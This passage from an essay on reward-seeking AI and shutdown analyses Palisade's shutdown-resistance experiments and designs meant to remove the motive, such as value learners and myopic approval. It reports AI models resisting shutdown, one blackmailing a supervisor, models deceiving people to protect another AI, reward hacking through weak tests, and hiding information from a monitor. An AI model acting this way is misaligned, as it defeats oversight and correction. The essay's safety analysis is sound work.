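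This affects the argument about self-rewarders differently, because that argument doesn't assume that all goals are equally likely. It does require evidence that a real system wants only its own reward. If training shapes goals as effectively as Thorstad suggests, it could produce a system that cares about its users. It could also produce one that cares about its scores, since training adjusts the system according to those scores. The theorems don't show which kind training would produce, so it makes sense to look at what AI systems have done when someone tried to switch them off.

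### Shutdown in the laboratory

The best-known experiments on shutdown resistance come from Palisade Research, an AI safety organization that first published results in 2025. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) gives the fuller account. The researchers gave thirteen language models a list of math problems. Partway through, a message warned the model that requesting the next problem would trigger its shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad reports that three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

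Nobody had yet told these models to accept the shutdown. When the user's message included an instruction to allow it, resistance fell to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 67% when the user made clear that the instruction held even if the task was unfinished, and to 2% when the user said that it took priority over every other instruction.

The models were also consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, the text that developers use to set a model up, than when it was in the user's message. In some conditions, models interfered with the shutdown up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. Palisade, quoted in Futurism's *Go Out Swinging*, says that clearer instructions reduce resistance but often do not eliminate it, and that AI models will often face conflicting instructions in the real world.

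Two Google DeepMind researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, offered a less worrying explanation, which was that the models had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and it wasn't obvious which instruction mattered more. BlueDot, which published a one-week project to replicate the experiment, says they attribute the behavior to ambiguity rather than self-preservation. According to Thorstad, the two researchers gave three leading models Palisade's stronger instruction and also explained that they could go through with the shutdown by continuing to request problems, and resistance disappeared completely. It also disappeared when the researchers told the models that they were being shut down so that they could be wiped and replaced by a more capable system.

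That last result doesn't fit well with a desire to stay in operation, since a model that wanted to keep running should resist more when told it will be permanently deleted. Thorstad adds that the study covers one harmless task and that, once the models had clear instructions, most of the resistance came from Grok 4. This seems a fair reading of these models, all of which are now at least a year old. But Palisade is still right that a safeguard is weak if it works only when someone words it perfectly, whatever the model's motive.

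Reward could still be involved. In a comment under Palisade's 2025 post, *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models*, a reader suggested that the models behaved as if they were still in training and a hidden grader would score them at the end. Such a model would finish the problems rather than follow an instruction if it thought the problems mattered more to its score. The reader predicted that the models would stop resisting if the prompt described grading rules that gave points for respecting a shutdown. The suggestion fits later evidence that o3 became more attentive to graders as its training went on.

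It would be a different motive from Dewey's, however. The following table gives the simplest predictions for three kinds of model.

| What the model wants | Shutdown before the task is finished | Shutdown after the task is finished | Clear instruction to allow shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| To finish the task | resists | accepts | accepts if it treats the instruction as part of the task |
| A high score for this task | resists if it expects points for finishing | accepts | accepts if it expects points for obeying |
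| Reward that continues indefinitely | resists | resists | resists |

The results fit the first two rows but don't show which is right, because a clear instruction changes both the task and what a sensible grader would reward. They don't fit the third. But a self-rewarder that suspected a test, or expected resistance to fail, would also allow the shutdown, so good behavior here doesn't rule one out. A useful further test would announce the shutdown after the model has solved its last problem. A model that wants to finish the task would then have no reason to object, and neither would one that already has its score. Dewey's agent would object, because it would lose future rewards.

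Other experiments show stronger resistance for less obvious reasons. In one that Thorstad describes, Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor called off the shutdown. It was plainly trying to stay on, and it had no unfinished math problems that would explain why. But the experiment, as Thorstad describes it, offered the model no reward for staying on, so it doesn't show what goal the model was pursuing.

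In April, Fortune (2026) reported on a working paper from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz. Researchers gave seven models a task that would lead to the shutdown of a different AI model, and all seven acted to protect it, including by deceiving people and disabling the shutdown. An agent that values only its own reward would have allowed the shutdown, unless it expected something in return. Something beyond their own reward signals moved these seven models. AI systems can therefore resist shutdown without being self-rewarders, and an engineer who removed the desire for reward might not remove the resistance.

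## Designs meant to remove the motive

Dewey's argument applies only if the agent maximizes its future reward and could still lose it. Most proposed designs change what the agent maximizes. A few keep the same reward and change how far ahead the agent looks or whether it wants to keep running.

### Scoring futures instead of rewards

Dewey's own first alternative was the *observation-utility maximizer*. It follows a rule that he numbered (2):

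$$y_k = \arg\max_{y_k} \sum_{x_k\,yx_{k+1:m}} U(yx_{\le m})\; P(yx_{\le m} \mid yx_{<k}\,y_k)$$

The only difference from formula (1) is that $U(yx_{\le m})$ replaces the sum of rewards. The designers write $U$, a fixed function that scores a whole life of actions and observations. The agent predicts the lives that might follow from each action, scores them with $U$, and picks the action with the highest average score.

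Suppose the cleaning robot has 1,000 steps left and could keep the floors clean for 600 of them. A reward maximizer expects a reward of 600 from cleaning and close to 1,000 from writing 1s to its counter. If the robot instead has a $U$ that counts steps with clean floors, cleaning still scores 600, but writing 1s for all 1,000 steps scores 0 because the floors stay dirty. Rewriting $U$ to return the maximum also scores 0, because the robot judges that plan with its current $U$.

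This removes Dewey's premise that the agent maximizes reward. His other premises still hold, because a technician can switch this robot off, and it can't clean while it is off. If clean floors are worth 0.6 a step to the patient robot, bolting the hatch raises its expected total from about 55 to 300. That is the same proportion as before, so the robot would still give up 154 steps of work to fit the bolt.

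The robot's owners have less reason to stop it, because it is doing its job. It might also let a better robot take over, but only if its designers wrote $U$ carefully. $U$ scores what this robot does and observes, so the designers would have to give it credit for floors that its replacement cleans, even though it will never see them.

The robot could also tape a photograph of a clean floor over its lens. $U$ can penalize this in principle, because it depends on the robot's actions as well as its observations. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* points out that if some fixed way of behaving reliably does the task, a function exists that rewards only that exact behavior. The practical difficulty with formula (2) is that somebody has to write $U$ by hand, and designers who could specify the right behavior in such detail would hardly need an agent to find it.

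### The dispute of 2011

When Dewey circulated his draft, Curt Welch, Bill Hibbard and Tim Tyler all doubted that formula (2) described a different kind of agent.

Welch objected in Tyler's newsgroup thread that an observation-utility maximizer must have one part that calculates expected value and another that picks actions to make the calculated value high. Welch saw the second part as a reward maximizer whose reward comes from the first. Both parts are physical hardware that the machine can alter, so the draft's appendix on the bad behavior of reward maximizers should also apply to this design.

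Dewey replied that the machine may be able to alter its calculator but would have no motive to do so. It tries to bring about futures that score highly according to $U$, and a future in which a tampered calculator displays a high number is generally not one of them.

Dewey is right about any machine that actually follows formula (2). Welch conflated making the calculator's output high with using the calculator to compare plans. If the robot uses the current calculator to score the plan "rig the calculator", the plan gets a low score.

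But Welch also thought that no practical AI would choose actions by simulating futures, and he offered TD-Gammon as a model. This backgammon program learned to estimate its chance of winning from any position by adjusting its estimates after each game. In a machine trained this way, the reward it receives determines what it comes to value, and it has no separate $U$ for judging a plan to tamper with that reward. Tyler disagreed with Welch about what was practical and expected machine intelligences to work more or less by prediction. Part of the disagreement was therefore about which machines people would build, and Dewey's reply doesn't settle that.

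Hibbard offered a translation. The draft assigned utility to an outcome $\omega$, an overall effect of the agent's life, which the agent could infer only with some probability. Hibbard defined a reward that arrives entirely at the last step:

$$r_m = \sum_{\omega} U(\omega)\,P(\omega \mid yx_{\le m}), \qquad r_i = 0 \text{ for } i < m$$

An agent that maximizes this reward makes the same choices as the observation-utility maximizer, so Hibbard asked why only one of them would behave badly.

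Dewey answered that rewards are part of what an agent observes. They come from its environment, so nobody can define one to equal a formula. Hibbard's algebra works only if the reward that arrives always equals the formula's correct value, whatever the agent has done to its hardware. It therefore describes a reward maximizer that can't tamper with its reward. If an engineer built the translated agent with a real wire to carry $r_m$, the agent would predict the rewards a rigged wire would deliver, and the two designs would behave differently.

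Tyler objected that neither kind of agent has a characteristic way of behaving, because both can be made to do almost anything. If you could program a reinforcement learner's reward function and give it false memories from before it was switched on, he argued, you could train it to produce any finite sequence of actions in response to any finite sequence of observations. Dewey had written in the draft that observation-utility maximizers are just as flexible, since you can reproduce any agent's behavior with a $U$ that gives 1 to the lives that agent would lead and 0 to all others.

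This doesn't make reward maximizers safe. Tyler's training has to cover every situation in advance, and it is little evidence of how a capable learner would act when it first meets an unguarded reward counter. It does show that formula (2) doesn't guarantee safety by itself, because safety depends on the choice of $U$. If the designers choose a $U$ that adds up the rewards in the agent's observations, formula (2) reduces to formula (1).

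Dewey told Tyler that universal action was "good food for thought" and conceded that his account of wireheading had not convinced people. Tyler granted that Dewey's design had one advantage. If the critic is part of the agent, its designers can build in the goal, whereas an agent with an outside critic has to work out the goal from the reward signal.

### Learning the right values

Dewey didn't want designers to write the whole of $U$ by hand either. His *value learner* starts with many candidate utility functions and treats its experience as evidence about which is right. Its rule is formula (3):

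$$y_k = \arg\max_{y_k} \sum_{x_k\,yx_{k+1:m}} P_1(yx_{\le m} \mid yx_{<k}\,y_k) \sum_U U(yx_{\le m})\,P_2(U \mid yx_{\le m})$$

$P_1$ predicts how the agent's life will go, as $P$ did before. $P_2$ gives the probability that a particular $U$ is the right one, given everything that has happened in that life. The agent scores each possible life with every candidate $U$ and weights each score by the probability it would assign to that $U$ at the end of that life.

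*Value learners & wireheading*, a LessWrong post, illustrates this with a drone delivering a sandwich without knowing whether you are at home or at work. Suppose a correct delivery is worth 1, asking where you are subtracts 0.1, and the two places are equally likely. If the drone judged plans by its present beliefs, either destination would be worth 0.5, and asking first would reduce that to 0.4. Formula (3) uses the beliefs the drone will have after asking, so asking is worth 0.9.

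A value learner has no reason to fill a reward counter, unless $P_2$ treats the counter as evidence. But it has a new incentive to arrange the evidence so that an easy goal looks like the right one. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* describes a chess-playing agent that uses its reward to learn which results are good. The agent thinks there is a 2/3 chance that losing is worth −1 and a 1/3 chance that it is worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 either way.

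A loss without sensor tampering is therefore worth $\frac{2}{3}(-1) + \frac{1}{3}(1) = -\frac{1}{3}$. If the agent instead loses on purpose and rigs its sensor to report a reward of 1, it will become certain that losing is good, because only that theory fits a reward of 1 after a loss. The loss is worth 1 when scored by the agent's future beliefs, so an unrestricted learner will lose and rig the sensor.

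Everitt and Hutter propose forbidding any action that would make two of the agent's predictions differ: the reward it expects to observe, and the reward it would expect from its beliefs about what is good. If the agent loses without tampering with its sensor, both predictions give a one-in-three chance of a reward of 1. If it loses and rigs the sensor, it is certain to observe a 1, but its beliefs about losing still give a one-in-three chance, so rigging the sensor is forbidden. The agent then compares an expected value of −1/3 for losing with 0 for the neutral position, and avoids losing.

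Experiments on this design used a toy world of 20 states. An ordinary reward maximizer always went to a state where a faulty sensor reported the highest reward. Under most settings, the restricted learner could choose only among states with accurate sensors. The supporting proof covers one action followed by one reward. It also requires designers to supply initial beliefs about utility that agree with the agent's forecasts whenever its sensors are working. How to do that reliably remained an open question.

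The restriction rests on the principle that choosing to look for evidence shouldn't change, on average, what the agent expects to find. For example, seeing milk in the fridge should make you more confident that you have some, but merely opening the door shouldn't. Everitt and Hutter took the principle from Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), which works out when some value-learning agents violate it and describes an "indifferent" agent that never does.

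An AI may have the same motive to tamper with people as with sensors. *Value learners & wireheading* proposes a "magic button" test for this. For an AI that flags pictures of the digit 9 and learns from people's corrections, the test is whether pressing a button that rewrote human brains would raise its expected score. If it would, the design is faulty, even though nobody expects an AI this limited to find such a button. A cleaning robot that learns from its owner's wishes might also score higher if its owner stopped minding dirt.

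The post adds that formula (3) is less of an advance on formula (2) than it looks. The inner sum over candidates turns each life into a single number, so it is itself a fixed utility function:

$$\bar U(yx_{\le m}) = \sum_U U(yx_{\le m})\,P_2(U \mid yx_{\le m})$$

Designers must now write $P_2$, a complete account of what counts as evidence about value, instead of $U$. That may be easier, but a mistake in $P_2$ is as permanent as a mistake in $U$. The formula also requires far too much computation, and shortcuts create other problems. For example, an agent that looks only $N$ steps ahead would want its next self to look $N-1$ steps ahead, so that both care about the same stretch of time.

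Dewey's remaining premises apply to a value learner much as they do to an agent with a fixed $U$. A value learner needs to keep running to learn the right goal and pursue it. Its uncertainty about the goal gives it some reason to listen to people, since they know things it doesn't. But *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* notes that an agent strongly motivated to learn its user's preferences might interrogate the user by force.

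### Goals about the world behind the senses

Hibbard criticized Dewey's proposal and then offered his own. His agent builds a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from the state of that model. Hibbard compares this with his feelings about his dogs. He couldn't see or hear them as he wrote, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen, and he cared about their actual well-being.

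In one of his examples, the agent watches a switch through a sensor, and the switch may change position at random every fourth step. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts the switch's next position. It can also override its sensor and choose what it sees. While it watches the real switch, it predicts three steps out of four correctly and guesses on the fourth, averaging 0.875. If it overrides the sensor permanently, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5, so it leaves the sensor alone. For the same reason, a cleaning robot built this way would not tape a photograph over its camera lens.

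The protection depends on the world staying unpredictable. Hibbard acknowledges that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model would no longer gain anything by continuing to observe. He also relies on two examples rather than a general proof. Because nobody knows in advance what the agent's model will look like, designers must describe what they care about, such as a certain person's health, and hope the description matches something in the model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps looking.

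*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* describes a further problem with utility functions that depend on an agent's model of the world. Suppose a cleaning robot's model stores 90% confidence that the floor is clean as the pair (0.9, 0.1), and an updated model stores the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A utility function that reads the first number as the probability of a clean floor would now reward the robot for dirt. An agent that foresees this has a reason to prevent updates to its own model, including ones its engineers want to make.

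Hibbard's agent could use most of the resources on Dewey's list. Hibbard himself suggests that such agents may want to increase their ability to observe the environment, which takes equipment and energy.

### Judging a change by the present reward function

A designer can also keep an ordinary reward function and build a *current-reward-function agent*, which scores the whole future with the function installed now. The "realistic" and "ignorant" agents described by Everitt and colleagues used their present utility function in the same way.

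*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* uses the example of a small grid world where an agent can push diamonds and rocks into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but somebody has set up the reward function wrongly, so at each step it gives a reward of 1 for every rock in the goal area and −1 for every diamond. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the settings. Two tiles also let the agent change the settings itself.

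Take a grid with one diamond and two rocks, and compare what three agents expect to earn per step once they have finished pushing.

| Agent | If it avoids the user | If it meets the user | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward maximizer | 3 | 3 | makes both objects pay 1 and collects everything |
| Present function, foresees its own later behavior | 2 | −1 | avoids the user and collects rocks |
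| Present function, ignores the effect of later changes | 2 | 2 | takes the direct route past the user, then collects the diamond |

The agent in the middle row leaves the settings alone, so it doesn't wirehead. But it can foresee that after a correction it would push the diamond in and leave the rocks out, which is worth −1 under its present reward function. By protecting that function, it also protects the mistake in it. A robot of this kind would stop anyone from rigging its counter, but it would also bolt the hatch to keep out a technician with better software.

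The agent in the bottom row expects no gain from avoiding the user or from seeking a correction. After a correction, it follows the new function.

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had used the same idea in 2016 to make agents safe to interrupt. A robot that plans as if the technician's visits never affected its later behavior expects no benefit from bolting the door. This is an unusual challenge to Dewey's argument because people can still stop the machine, but it no longer takes that into account when it plans.

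The drawback is that the agent doesn't guard against harmful changes either. If a thief or a software fault is about to corrupt its reward function, the agent will do nothing to prevent it. The guarantee also holds only under certain assumptions, including that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could read the function, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The analysis also covers only tampering, so an agent that accepts corrections to its reward function may still want a great deal of energy for collecting diamonds.

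### Reward that ends with the episode

All these designs assume that engineers can specify how an agent evaluates its plans. Companies that train neural networks have less control, but they can choose which rewards an action gets credit for.

One option is to divide the work into *episodes* and count only the reward within each one. If the robot's episode ends on Sunday night, a technician who comes on Monday can't reduce its reward for that episode. This resembles a short horizon, which left the impatient robot unwilling to give up even one step of reward for a bolt. The design works only if the agent can't postpone the end of the episode.

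*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) includes an experiment in which an agent in a grid world earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 with each step. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Agents that looked far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one of the two boxes so that they could score with both. Scoring with the second box increases the total reward as long as it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. This is a small example of Dewey's freedom from interference, since the agent blocks the camera that would have stopped it from earning more.

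The method that Farquhar and colleagues propose, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", goes further and credits each action only with the reward for that step. So that the agent can still learn to do long tasks, an overseer adds a second reward for how useful the action looks for the future. The agent picks the action that maximizes

$$r^I + r^A$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. The overseer has to give this approval without waiting to see how things turn out. In the camera world, an agent trained in this way put one box in the hole and left the camera alone.

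They also tried the method on a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, in two tasks with two steps each. In one, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code and was rewarded if the code passed those tests. A second model checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct tests that almost any code would pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with the new method got a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

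In the other task, the model first summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the applicant's cash flow gave the right answer 70% of the time and nationality gave it every time. Ordinary training produced a model that scored higher than it could have without using nationality, although a monitor found almost no mention of it. The model had encoded nationality in the summary's tone, describing a Welsh teacher's finances favorably and the same finances more doubtfully when the teacher was English. The model trained with approval scored about as well as honest decisions allow, and changing the nationality made no difference.

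The monitor seems to have mattered less than expected. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the ordinary model still hid the information. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

The results depended on keeping approval separate from outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgment of a summary with the result of passing it to a frozen copy of the model, the hidden signals came back.

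A robot trained this way may still learn to reward itself by writing a 1 to the counter, because the reward is immediate. Farquhar and colleagues say they can't prevent cheating that takes a single step. They also prove that such an agent has an incentive to control its present reward and approval, but not future ones. The robot therefore has no such incentive to bolt the hatch, which would protect only later rewards that it gets no credit for. It could still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action. A network might also have acquired long-term goals from another part of its training, which this method would not remove.

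This limits the agent to learning plans that look good to its overseer. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues therefore meant their method for later systems whose plans people could no longer evaluate, and did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

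Capping the reward has fewer drawbacks, but it only weakens the agent's motive to seek resources and resist being stopped, because an agent that has reached the cap still gains a little from each reduction in the risk of losing its reward. Guaranteeing the maximum reward whatever the agent does would remove its reason to tamper with its reward function, as *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* notes, but it would also remove its reason to work.

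### Agents that want to be off

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose building AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. Such a system would have no reason to resist being stopped. If it became capable enough to escape its owners' control, it would switch itself off, so the design would also act as a tripwire that reveals dangerous abilities. Martin and colleagues hoped their suicidal agent would act as a tripwire too.

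To get work out of an agent that wants to be shut down, its owners must prevent it from shutting itself down and offer shutdown in exchange for the work. A cleaning robot, for example, would be switched off after it cleaned the floors. The agent will work only as well as it must to be shut down, and the design suits a single task better than a service that has to run for years.

Trouble starts if the owners are slow to shut the robot down. Suppose it receives a reward of −1 for every step it operates and has only a 0.1% chance of being stopped at each step. With the patient robot's discount factor of 0.999, its expected total reward is about −500. If it did something alarming enough to raise that chance to 50%, the expected total would be about −2. It would therefore have a strong reason to frighten people, and possibly to hurt them. Goldstein and Robinson discuss this danger of manipulation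 and argue that their approach can overcome it. One precaution is to make shutdown easy to obtain, so that a small threat is enough, but this also makes it harder to get work out of the robot.

The robot's behavior depends on how its goal is worded. If a single shutdown satisfies the goal, the robot has no reason to care what happens afterwards. But if the goal is to *stay* off, anyone who might restart the robot is a threat, so before shutting down it would have a reason to destroy its own hardware and backups, and perhaps to act against the people who could rebuild it. Such a robot would want to be free from interference as much as Dewey's does.
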